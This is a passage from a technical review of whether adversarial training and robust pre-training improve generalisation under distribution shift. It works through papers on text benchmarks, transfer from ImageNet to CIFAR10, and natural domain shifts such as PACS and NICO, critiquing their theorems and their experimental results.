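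The gap between scores on the training source and the shifted source can also make adversarial training look helpful when it isn't. When the model was trained on MSRvid and tested on Images, $\ell_\infty$ training lowered the score on Images from 84.12 to 83.11. It lowered the score on MSRvid more, from 98.55 to 96.65, so the reported gap shrank from 14.43 to 13.54 even though the model did worse on both sources. When the model was trained on Images and tested on MSRvid, $\ell_\infty$ training shrank the gap by 2.56 points, 1.99 of which came from the lower score on Images.

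The other two tasks do not have this problem, because the unshifted accuracies of the two groups on SST-2, IMDb and telephone calls are within three points of each other. The shifted accuracies on these tasks are Yi and colleagues' best evidence for text.

### Harder shifts

Altinisik and colleagues used sentiment analysis to compare several ways of making language models robust. They found that perturbing embeddings improved generalisation significantly, whereas perturbing the words themselves, or adding altered text before fine-tuning, gave more protection against attacks. By generalisation they mean performance on unseen data, which need not come from a different source. Their result therefore supports Zhu and colleagues' finding more directly than the claim about distribution shift. It also suggests that robustness to small changes in embeddings is a poor substitute for robustness to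 changes in wording.

Their simplest model shows why lower sensitivity need not help on distant inputs. It predicts $y=\theta x$ and adds a penalty for changing its prediction when $x$ changes by $\delta$. The best slope is then

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_ix_iy_i}{\sum_i(x_i^2+\delta^2)}.$$

With one training point at $x=1$, $y=0.5$ and $\delta=0.5$, the slope is 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the true rule is $y=0.5x$, the error is 0.1 at the training point but 0.3 at $x=3$.

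Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the usual tests of robustness to shifted text are too easy. They averaged the embeddings of all the texts in each dataset and compared the averages by cosine similarity, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. SST and IMDb scored 84.62, one of the highest values among the sentiment datasets they compared. Both contain film reviews, though the IMDb reviews are about twelve times as long.

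Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones chosen partly because models do badly on them. For sentiment, they trained T5-large on Amazon product reviews. Its accuracy was 90.94% on other Amazon reviews and 92.69% on IMDb, but 49.90% on tweets and 47.38% on a dataset that includes sentences written to mislead a model. By comparison, Yi and colleagues' standard BERT lost 3.5 points from SST-2 to IMDb and at most 1.5 points on the MNLI shifts.

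Yuan and colleagues tested five well-known methods for improving robustness on BOSS. Some helped slightly in particular cases, but overall they did not significantly improve on standard fine-tuning. This result is compatible with a gain of one or two points on film reviews, but makes it less likely that a method which helps on mild shifts will also reverse a drop of 40 points.

BOSS also shows that accuracy on the original data is an unreliable guide to accuracy on shifted data. For sentiment, shifted accuracy rose steadily with original accuracy, but more slowly. If the same holds for film reviews, the 0.52 points that $\ell_2$ training added on IMDb would account for at most about a third of the 1.53 points it added on SST-2. For models trained on MNLI and tested on deliberately difficult sentence pairs, shifted accuracy first fell as original accuracy rose, then recovered, so a method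 could improve accuracy on the original data and still reduce it on shifted data.

### Large language models

BERT-base is tiny by current standards, and people often use large language models without fine-tuning them for a task. Yuan and colleagues used 2023 models to compare fine-tuned smaller models with large models given a few examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models did better on unshifted data, and the large models did better on shifted data. But the models, their pre-training data and the way they learned the task all differed, so the comparison cannot show what adversarial training would add.

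It is also hard to tell which text is shifted for a model trained on much of the internet. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tests existing models on altered prompts and on two datasets that it assumes lie outside the training distribution. If a model has already seen similar reviews, a high score may reflect familiarity rather than robustness.

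FreeLB is still in use, at least on smaller models. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry designed to judge an argument's logic independently of its content. A version with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a version with a less compute-intensive penalty for inconsistent predictions. Both versions also included other robustness methods, so the tie does not show how much FreeLB contributed. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model because the extra passes took too long.

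None of these studies trains the same large language model with and without embedding perturbations and compares its accuracy on shifted text. It is therefore unclear whether the gains on BERT-base carry over to large models. A convincing test would need several random seeds, a perturbation radius set relative to the size of the embeddings, and shifts as hard as those in BOSS.

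## Does a robust pre-trained model transfer its advantage to new tasks?

Developers usually take a large network pre-trained on a large general dataset, such as ImageNet, and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for their task. Yi and colleagues argue that pre-training should be adversarial, because a model with low worst-case risk is a better starting point for fine-tuning. Their theorems give no guarantee for datasets as different as ImageNet and CIFAR10, but in their experiment adversarial pre-training raised accuracy on corrupted images by one to two points. Other studies suggest that robust pre-training helps most when fine-tuning is brief or changes few of the weights.

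### The cost of changing datasets

Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of the pre-training images and $P_0$ the distribution of images in the new task, often called the downstream task. Theorem 4 of Yi and colleagues assumes that the pre-trained model has a worst-case risk of at most $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ over the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ around $Q_0$. Then, for the same weights and the same radius,

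$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)\le\epsilon_{\text{pre}}+2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0),$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance.

The proof again uses $g(x)$, the highest loss within $r$ of $x$. Under $W_\infty$ the worst-case risk around a distribution is the average of $g$ over it, so moving from $Q_0$ to $P_0$ changes the worst-case risk by

$$\int g(x)\,\big(dP_0(x)-dQ_0(x)\big)\le M\int|dP_0(x)-dQ_0(x)|=2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0).$$

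The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Since $g$ is never negative, the integral can grow only where $P_0$ has more mass than $Q_0$. This excess mass totals $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)$, so the integral grows by at most $M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)$. For example, suppose 90% of the new task's images come from $Q_0$ and 10% are of a kind that never occurs in pre-training. The total variation distance is then 0.1. With $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}=0.05M$, the printed bound is $0.25M$ and the sharper bound is $0.15M$. A model that fails completely on the new kind of image could have a worst-case risk of $0.145M$, so the sharper bound is nearly exact in this example.

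Theorem 4 also bounds the adversarial loss on the $n$ training images of the new task, before any fine-tuning. This bound adds the term $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\theta)/(2n)}$, which is about $0.005M$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 and $\theta=0.05$. As with held-out test images, the term is small because the pre-trained weights do not depend on these images.

For $W_2$, Theorem 5 has the same right-hand side but a much stronger condition. To cover shifts of size $s$ in the new task, the pre-trained model must have a low worst-case risk within a distance of

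$$\sqrt{2D^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)+s^2}$$

of $Q_0$, where $D$ is the largest $\ell_1$ distance between two images. If pictures of $224\times224$ pixels can use the whole brightness range from 0 to 1, then $D=150{,}528$, while no two pictures are more than 388 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. The required radius passes 388 once the total variation distance exceeds about one in 300,000. The ball then contains every distribution of such pictures, including $P_0$ itself, so the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove.

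The duality formula removes the need for a larger radius. For any price $\gamma$, its inner supremum $\varphi_\gamma(x)$ lies between 0 and $M$, so the average of $\varphi_\gamma$ also changes by at most $M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)$ between the two datasets. Hence

$$\sup_{P:\,W_2(P_0,P)\le s}R_P(w)\le\gamma s^2+\mathbb{E}_{Q_0}[\varphi_\gamma(x)]+M\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0).$$

With the best $\gamma$, the first two terms equal the worst-case risk within $s$ of $Q_0$. The $W_2$ theorem therefore holds at the original radius with $M$ in place of $2M$.

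### ImageNet and CIFAR10 are too far apart

The printed bounds are vacuous once the total variation distance reaches one half. The sharper versions are useful only when $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is below $M(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0))$, which is small when the datasets have few images in common.

If a test guesses which of two datasets an image comes from, the total variation distance between the datasets is at least 1 minus the sum of the test's error rates on each. CIFAR10 images look blurred when enlarged to ImageNet size. Suppose a test based on sharpness misclassified 1% of the images from each dataset. The distance would then be at least 0.98, and even if a pre-trained model had zero worst-case risk on ImageNet, the upper bound on its CIFAR10 risk would be at least $0.98M$.

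Yi and colleagues say that more pre-training images should help, because adversarial pre-training on $m$ images reduces $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$. That rate depends on their sampling bound, which is vacuous, and assumes that the adversarial loss can get close to zero. Adding ImageNet images also does not bring ImageNet's distribution closer to CIFAR10's.

Total variation is an odd choice here because a change in brightness too small to see can raise it to 1. If $W_\infty(P_0,Q_0)\le s$, the triangle inequality gives a better result: every distribution within $r$ of the new distribution $P_0$ is within $r+s$ of the pre-training distribution $Q_0$. A model with low worst-case risk within $r+s$ of $Q_0$ therefore also has low worst-case risk within $r$ of $P_0$, with no extra term in the bound. This would cover a slightly brighter copy of ImageNet, but CIFAR10 is far from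 ImageNet in $W_\infty$ too.

### New labels and new weights

The proofs use one loss function for both tasks. But before fine-tuning an ImageNet network on CIFAR10, a developer replaces its 1,000-output last layer with a new ten-output layer. The ImageNet loss doesn't measure the new layer's errors. If the new layer gives every class the same probability, the cross-entropy is $\ln10\approx2.30$, however robust the layers below it are.

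Using the same images in both tasks does not guarantee that the advantage transfers. Suppose pre-training teaches a model to tell cats from dogs, and the new task is to say whether the same photographs show an indoor or an outdoor scene. The total variation distance between the images is zero, so the theorem would give a worst-case risk of $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$, yet the model has learned nothing about the new labels. Comparing the distributions of labeled images would avoid this error, but the distance would then be 1 whenever the tasks have no labels in common. Yi and colleagues remark that their loss also covers pre-training in which a language model predicts hidden words. This makes the pre-training risk well defined but does not connect it to the risk on film reviews.

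Both theorems also cover only the model before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning lowers the loss on unaltered images and can undo the robustness of the original weights. Yi and colleagues' convergence result applies to adversarial fine-tuning, but after the first few steps its bound no longer depends on the starting weights. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect a robust start to matter after long training.

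They add that standard pre-training may also satisfy the condition, citing proofs that standard training, if run long enough, finds the most input-robust model under certain assumptions. They argue for adversarial training because it finds this model much faster, at least for linear models.

### The experiment on CIFAR10-C

Yi and colleagues pre-trained ResNet34 networks on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR10 pictures enlarged to $224\times224$ pixels and tested them on CIFAR10-C. They also trained networks on the enlarged pictures without pre-training. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

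| Fine-tuning | No pre-training | Standard pre-training | Adversarial pre-training, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.59% | 69.69% | 70.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 71.89% | 71.87% | 73.69% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 72.54% | 73.86% | 75.06% |

Pre-training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit gave 70.68% with standard fine-tuning and 73.89% with adversarial $\ell_2$ fine-tuning. Switching from standard to adversarial pre-training added 0.9 to 2.0 points, while switching from standard to adversarial fine-tuning added 2.2 to 4.4. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR10 under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, without pre-training, did better than any adversarially pre-trained network with standard fine-tuning.

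With standard fine-tuning, adversarial pre-training helped mainly on noise. Compared with standard pre-training, $\ell_2$ adversarial pre-training raised accuracy on the three types of noise by 5.5 points on average and lowered it by 0.2 points on the other 12 corruptions. With $\ell_\infty$ adversarial pre-training, accuracy rose by 3.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. Adversarial pre-training helped more broadly when followed by $\ell_2$ adversarial fine-tuning, raising accuracy on the other 12 corruptions by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

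Enlarging the pictures mattered far more than pre-training. Without pre-training, enlarging them raised the standard network's accuracy from 57.75% to 68.59% and cut the advantage of adversarial training from 13–16 points to 3–4. The advantage may have shrunk partly because a fixed $\ell_2$ limit allows less change on larger pictures. Copying each pixel into a $7\times7$ block multiplies the $\ell_2$ norm of any change by seven, so a limit of $2/12$ on the enlarged picture corresponds to about 0.024 on the original.

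The experiment may also understate what pre-training can do. Fine-tuning otherwise used the settings for training from scratch, with 200 passes through the data and a learning rate that starts at 0.1. Training for that long with such large steps can overwrite much of what a network learned before. Standard pre-training on ImageNet's more than one million images even slightly lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR10 pictures, from 95.21% to 94.65%.

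Yi and colleagues again do not report how much their results vary between runs. If random seeds matter as little here as in Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, chance alone is unlikely to explain consistent gains of one to two points.

### Robust features help most when they stay fixed

Before this experiment, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had fine-tuned an adversarially pre-trained ImageNet network on CIFAR images. The fine-tuned network was considerably more accurate on clean images than a network trained adversarially from scratch, but less resistant to attacks. With only a few training images per class, it was both more accurate and more resistant.

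Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested whether robust pre-training improves transfer to 12 image datasets. They used four architectures and several perturbation limits for adversarial training, chose the best combination for each dataset, then repeated the comparison ten times with new random seeds. They tested transfer both by training only a new linear classifier on the frozen network's outputs and by fine-tuning all the weights.

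| Test accuracy | Standard pre-training | Robust pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, frozen network | 81.29% | 95.50% |
| CIFAR10, all weights fine-tuned | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Mean of 12 datasets, frozen network | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| Mean of 12 datasets, all weights fine-tuned | 86.6% | 87.3% |

Fine-tuning all the weights shrinks the average advantage from 5.1 points to less than one. Both figures compare accuracy on ordinary test images from the new task, so they are evidence that robust features can help there, but not that they help after a distribution shift. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues also argue for adversarial pre-training in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020).

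Robust networks can transfer better than standard ones even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. In one comparison by Salman and colleagues, a robust network with 56.78% accuracy on ImageNet reached 97.27% on CIFAR10, while a standard network with 73.66% reached 96.08%. However, among networks trained with the same limit on the size of input changes, those more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR10.

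The best limit depended on the dataset. For CIFAR-10 it was an $\ell_2$ radius of 3.0, for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) it was 1.0, and for most of the others it was about a tenth as large. Salman and colleagues suspect that fine detail explains the difference. If two classes differ only by 0.5 in a single pixel, a network that ignores changes of size 1 cannot tell them apart. To test this, they shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to $32\times32$ pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with the limit in a similar way across datasets.

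CIFAR10 is especially well suited to showing the value of robust pre-training, because its enlarged pictures contain little fine detail. But Yi and colleagues pre-trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25, a twelfth of the best value that Salman and colleagues found for this dataset. A larger limit might have given a larger gain on CIFAR10-C. The same method might do little for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as telling aircraft models apart.

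### Robust pre-training before adversarial fine-tuning

Starting from a robust pre-trained model may be redundant if fine-tuning is also adversarial. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests this on six datasets with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each, using 40 pre-trained networks, five of them adversarially pre-trained. It compares fine-tuning all weights for 50 passes through the training data, all weights for five passes, and only the last layer for 50 passes. It measures accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and under three kinds of attack.

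After 50 training passes that updated all weights, the best network was a ConvNeXt-base, a large convolutional network. It had standard pre-training on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and averaged 66.0% over all datasets and test conditions. The best network with robust pre-training ranked ninth.

Those two networks differ in their pre-training data, so a fairer comparison holds the architecture and dataset fixed. The next table gives average accuracy for the five architectures that have both robust and standard versions pre-trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. All weights were fine-tuned for 50 epochs, either with the TRADES loss or with ordinary adversarial training (AT).

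| Architecture | TRADES, robust start | TRADES, standard start | AT, robust start | AT, standard start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 55.4% | 54.7% | 45.9% | 48.0% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 49.0% | 52.0% | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 26.3% |
| DeiT-small | 44.0% | 22.9% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| ViT-base | 30.9% | 41.7% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

Robust pre-training did better in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five, and the overall averages are within a point of each other. The pre-training recipes also differed in other ways, such as data augmentation, which could explain some of the large gaps in both directions. For the ConvNeXt-base with TRADES, robust pre-training added 0.7 points, whereas standard pre-training on the larger ImageNet-22k added 11.3.

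Robustly pre-trained networks did better when fine-tuning was limited, taking the top three places after five passes and the top eight when only the last layer was trained. These rankings add up how many competitors a network beats on each dataset and test condition. The lead is smaller in average accuracy. With only the last layer trained, the best robust network averaged 30.4% and the best of the others 27.0%, both far below the 66.0% of the best fully fine-tuned network. Robust pre-training is therefore more useful for saving computation than for reaching the highest accuracy. Because three of the five test conditions are attacks, the averages also reflect performance under attack more than performance under distribution shift.

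*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies the extreme case where the weights never change after pre-training. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models. It classifies points from bell-shaped clusters using labeled examples in its prompt. After adversarial pre-training on many such tasks, it is robust on tasks it has not seen, even though the examples in the prompt are unperturbed. With standard pre-training, it cannot reach the best possible robustness, however many tasks and examples it gets. Because the weights stay fixed, the proof does not need to account for a gap between initial and fine-tuned weights, but it covers only a model and data much simpler than those in the image experiments.

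### Does robustness explain why RoBERTa transfers better than BERT?

Hendrycks and colleagues found that RoBERTa does better than BERT on shifted text. Yi and colleagues suggest that this is because RoBERTa is more robust to small input changes. Both models learn by predicting hidden words, which may teach them to cope with damaged input, but RoBERTa trained on more text for more steps.

To test this, they compared the base versions of both models with a model that had the same structure but random weights. They took sentences from two GLUE tasks, MRPC (3,700 training examples) and CoLA (8,500), and perturbed the embeddings in three steps with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.001. They measured how much the output of the last layer before the classifier changed, using the $\ell_2$ norm of the change and the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed outputs. RoBERTa's output changed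 least and the random model's changed most.

The models rank in the same order for accuracy on shifted text, but this does not establish that robustness causes the better transfer. There are only three models, and those with more training are also more robust. More text and more training also give a model more knowledge of language, which would improve transfer even if robustness had no effect.

A small change in the last layer's output does not guarantee a small change in the loss either. If a model's output changes from $(100,\,1)$ to $(100,\,-1)$, the cosine similarity is 0.9998, but a classifier that uses the sign of the second number reverses its answer. The fixed limit of 0.001 also makes the attack weaker on a model with larger embeddings.

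A better test would pre-train several models on the same text for the same number of steps, perturb the embeddings to a different degree in each, then fine-tune them all the same way. If the more robust models did better on shifted reviews without doing better on ordinary ones, robustness would be a more convincing explanation.

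## Does the benefit extend to large natural shifts?

Adversarial training helped most on images with synthetic noise and blur. Many real shifts, such as from photographs to drawings or from one habitat to another, are larger and harder to describe. On four image datasets with such shifts, ordinary adversarial training did no better on average than standard training. The gain was clearer in a study of bird recordings, but the method combined perturbed inputs with several other changes to training.

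Yi and colleagues' bounds do not cover shifts as large as the one from photographs to cartoons. Their example is ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, in which most pixels differ from those in a photograph. Adversarial training might still help on cartoons even though the proof does not cover them, as it helped on noise far outside the ball.

### Pixel distance and meaning

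Pixel distance can be large even when a picture's meaning stays the same. Suppose every training picture of some class shows the same white square, ten pixels wide, in the same place on a black background, and the shift moves the square one pixel to the right. Ten pixels turn black and ten turn white, so 60 colour values, three per pixel, change by 1. The $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{60}\approx7.7$, about 46 times the $\ell_2$ limit in the main CIFAR10 experiments. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, about 128 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Since every picture changes in the same way, these are also the $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ distances between the old and new collections.

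A smaller change can alter the meaning. Filling a two-pixel gap in a white letter C turns it into an O. Only six colour values change, and the $\ell_2$ distance is about 2.4. A ball large enough to contain the moved square therefore also contains pictures in which a C has become an O. Adversarial training at that radius would teach the network to call the O a C, so a larger radius does not solve the problem.

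### Photographs, drawings and new backgrounds

DomainBed is a public testbed for comparing training methods on shifts between domains, meaning groups of images that share a source or style. A network trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the remaining one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, used it to compare standard and adversarial training of a ResNet-18. Four of their datasets contain natural images or drawings:

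- PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- OfficeHome shows everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- VLCS combines four collections of photographs.
- NICO shows objects in different surroundings, such as grass or snow.

The table gives accuracy on the unseen domains, with standard errors over three runs.

| Dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training | Difference (points) |
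|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7% ± 0.3 | 82.6% ± 0.4 | +0.9 |
| OfficeHome | 62.1% ± 0.1 | 62.1% ± 0.3 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 74.4% ± 1.0 | 76.2% ± 0.3 | +1.8 |
| NICO | 73.2% ± 1.9 | 69.7% ± 1.6 | −3.5 |
| Mean | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |

No difference exceeds two standard errors, so each could be due to chance. In a separate comparison with fixed training settings, adversarial training was 0.1 points better on average, and accuracy on NICO again fell, from 70.7% to 68.2%. The shift in PACS is the closest to the one in ImageNet-R, and the gain on PACS was less than one point.

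Wang and colleagues also trained the network from random weights on NICO, because its classes overlap with ImageNet's, but used ImageNet pre-training for the other three datasets. The lack of pre-training, as well as the kind of shift, could therefore explain the drop on NICO. They used a single perturbation size, 0.1, for all four datasets. On CIFAR10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training could help or hurt depending on the perturbation size, so a search over sizes might have changed Wang and colleagues' results.

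### One perturbation for a whole domain

Wang and colleagues then trained networks on NICO with perturbations of increasing $\ell_2$ size. Accuracy dropped sharply at large sizes when each image had its own perturbation, but not when all images in a domain shared one, a method known as universal adversarial training. They conclude that shared perturbations suit natural shifts better, because backgrounds such as grass or snow recur across a domain and contain repeating patterns.

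The result has a simpler possible explanation, which is that a shared perturbation is a weaker attack. For any limit $s$ on the size,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le s}\mathbb{E}\big[f(w,x+\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le s}f(w,x+\delta)\Big].$$

Suppose brightening one image raises its loss by 1 and darkening it lowers the loss by 1, while a second image responds the opposite way. Perturbing each image separately can raise the average loss by 1, but applying the same brightness change to both cannot raise it at all. Shared perturbations may therefore preserve accuracy better than separate ones of the same size simply because they interfere less with training.

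The inequality also shows that training on shared perturbations gives a weaker guarantee. This guarantee covers shifts that change every image in a domain by the same amount, whereas Yi and colleagues' theorems assume a low loss when each image changes in its own way. If shared perturbations help on natural shifts, those theorems do not explain why.

Wang and colleagues propose two versions of the shared method. Multiple-perturbation adversarial training (MAT) keeps $k$ perturbations for each domain $e$ and adds their weighted average to every image in it:

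$$\delta^e=\sum_{i=1}^k\alpha_i\delta_i,\qquad\alpha_i\ge0,\quad\sum_{i=1}^k\alpha_i=1,\quad\|\delta_i\|_2\le s.$$

At each training step, the method adjusts the perturbations and their weights to raise the loss, then updates the network to lower it. Wang and colleagues use 5 to 20 perturbations per domain.

Low-rank decomposed adversarial training (LDAT) uses one perturbation per domain and limits its rank. For images of $N\times N$ pixels, the perturbation of each colour channel is a product $AB$, where $A$ has $l$ columns and $B$ has $l$ rows. Its rank is therefore at most $l$, meaning that it is a sum of at most $l$ patterns, each of which multiplies one profile across the image by one profile down it. For example, vertical stripes have rank one, while random noise normally has the full rank $N$.

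MAT allows the same set of perturbations as ordinary universal training, whatever the value of $k$. A weighted average of perturbations within the limit is also within the limit, and setting all $k$ perturbations equal can produce any permitted perturbation. The worst perturbation is therefore the same for every $k$, and changing $k$ can only affect how well the training procedure finds it.

The next table gives the accuracy of both methods, with the change from standard training in brackets. It adds Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label during training but is misleading in the test domain.

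| Dataset | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.3% (+0.6) | 82.6% (+0.9) |
| OfficeHome | 64.5% (+2.4) | 61.0% (−1.1) |
| VLCS | 74.6% (+0.2) | 75.3% (+0.9) |
| NICO | 74.2% (+1.0) | 74.4% (+1.2) |
| Mean of these four | 73.9% (+1.1) | 73.3% (+0.5) |
| Colored MNIST | 65.4% (+37.3) | 52.5% (+24.4) |
| Mean of all five | 72.2% (+8.3) | 69.2% (+5.3) |

These means come from the individual results, because Wang and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels on two of their columns of averages.

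On the first four datasets, MAT gains about one point on average. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that gain is about 0.9 points, so the evidence for it is weak. The largest gain, on OfficeHome, has a standard error of 2.1 points.

The perturbations in these four experiments were also tiny, since both methods limited them to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.1. In an image of the usual $224\times224$ pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size spread evenly changes each value by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Training with such small changes seems unlikely to prepare a network for snow instead of grass.

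### The result on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST accounts for most of the advantage over all five datasets, and the comparison there favors the new methods because Wang and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on data from the test domain. They say this enlarges the differences between methods, which were marginal when the settings were chosen using the training domains. A developer without labeled data from the shifted distribution could not choose settings this way.

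They also searched over perturbation sizes from 0.1 to 100 for MAT and LDAT but kept the attack step of ordinary adversarial training at 0.1. Images in the standard version of this dataset have $28\times28$ pixels and two colour channels, so changing every value from 0 to 1 is a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of only about 40. The largest sizes therefore permit any change to the image, including a complete change of colour. MAT's 65.4% may be due more to a much larger perturbation than to the perturbation's structure. That result also has a large standard error of 8.1 points.

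When Wang and colleagues raised LDAT's $l$ on Colored MNIST to 200, 500 and 1,000, accuracy fell to 24.9%, 19.0% and 10.3%. They offer this as further evidence that low rank matters, but rank cannot explain the decline between these three settings. A $28\times28$ pattern cannot have a rank above 28, so all three allow the same patterns. Perhaps accuracy declines because the perturbation moves further per update when more numbers contribute to it.

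Their theorem does not establish the benefit either. It considers a linear classifier with one feature for the object and one for the background, and gives a lower bound on how much the classifier relies on the background. A lower bound cannot show that this reliance is small. Under a certain condition, the bound does not keep rising as the background becomes a better predictor of the label in training. But the condition holds only if the perturbation is more than about 80% as large as the background feature. Half of that ratio, which they describe as close to zero, must then be more than about 0.4.

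### Distance between features

Another remedy is to keep the Wasserstein ball but change the ground metric, so that a sketch of a horse can be close to a photograph of one. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, compare images by their features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$ is

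$$\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2,$$

and changing the label costs infinitely much. Their method alternates between training the network and searching for altered images that have a high loss but similar features. It adds these images to the training set with their original labels.

For small changes, we can work out what the search does to the loss. Treat the features as free to move, and let $v$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Moving the features by $u$ raises the loss by about $v\cdot u$ and costs $\tfrac\gamma2\|u\|_2^2$, so the best move is $u=v/\gamma$. The loss minus the penalty then exceeds the original loss by about

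$$\frac{\|v\|_2^2}{2\gamma}.$$

With a gradient of length 0.5 and $\gamma=5$, the increase is 0.025. Training on the worst images therefore penalises a loss that is steep in feature space.

The corresponding worst-case guarantee covers distributions whose features lie close to those of the training images. Whether this includes sketches depends on the network. Sketches whose features differ greatly from those of photographs lie far outside the ball, and the network is most likely to misclassify these sketches. If the network maps a horse and a donkey to the same features, the distance between them is zero even though their labels differ. As with word embeddings, rescaling the features also changes the distances without changing any prediction.

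Wang and colleagues tried this method on NICO. It reached 66.6%, compared with 73.2% for standard training. They cut the number of search steps from 15 to 5 to save time, so they tested a weakened version.

*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on changes of style. It uses CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with text, and alters the mean and variance of each feature channel. For example, if a channel has the values 1 and 3 at two places in an image, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Changing the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2 turns the values into 3 and 7. The second place still has the higher value, so part of the spatial pattern survives while the overall level and contrast change.

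Cheng and colleagues' method searches for the most damaging changes of this kind within a Wasserstein ball, then trains the model to learn similar representations of the original and altered images. They report better results than earlier methods on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and two other benchmarks. The full system also uses descriptions written by a language model and a separate store of knowledge about each training domain, so its overall score does not measure how much the worst-case search helps. They also note that distributionally robust optimisation has brought only limited practical gains on shifts between domains.

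### Distance between transformations

One can also measure a shift by the transformation that produces it. If that transformation is translation, moving the white square by one pixel counts as a distance of 1, however many colour values change. Turning a C into an O has an infinite distance because no translation can do it.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for distances of this kind, using a method that randomly transforms each input before classifying it. For example, suppose a classifier first moves the picture sideways by a random whole number of pixels, from five left to five right, with all eleven moves equally likely. If someone has already moved the picture one pixel to the right, the classifier sees positions from four left to six right. Ten of these eleven positions are the same as before, so the probability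 of a correct answer can change by at most $1/11$, or about 9.1 percentage points.

Moving a picture by $t$ pixels changes the probability by at most $t/11$. Averaging over all pictures shows that an average shift of $W_1$ pixels changes accuracy by at most $W_1/11$. If the randomised classifier is 90% accurate on $P_0$, it is at least about 80.9% accurate on any distribution where pictures have moved one pixel on average. These bounds hold if the object never leaves the frame.

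Kumar and colleagues prove the general version. If moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the distribution of its randomised copies by at most $\psi(t)$ in total variation, and $\psi$ is concave and increasing, then a shift of size $W_1$ changes accuracy by at most $\psi(W_1)$. They apply this bound to natural changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, and to adversarial shifts.

The bound of $1/11$ does not involve the number of pixels, so it avoids the enormous cell counts in the theorems of Yi and colleagues. Estimating the accuracy on $P_0$ requires only held-out images and a small term for sampling error. The classifier does not need adversarial training, but it must be accurate on randomly transformed inputs for the guarantee to be useful. However, the guarantee requires specifying the transformation in advance. Changing position or brightness cannot turn a photograph into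 a sketch, so guarantees of this kind do not cover PACS or ImageNet-R.

### Natural shifts from ImageNet

The best-known early comparison of natural and synthetic shifts is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). The paper evaluates 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including newly collected photographs and images altered by noise, simulated weather or adversarial attacks.

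Models that are more accurate on ordinary test images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so Taori and colleagues asked whether a model did better on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. For example, if models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on a new set of photographs, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 65% on the new set has an advantage of two percentage points.

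They found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no advantage on natural shifts. The main improvement came from training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left large gaps. These results cover models available in 2020, so they do not rule out a benefit from the smaller perturbation limits that Kireev and colleagues later found to work best on corruptions, or from adversarial training of newer networks.

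### Bird recordings from new places

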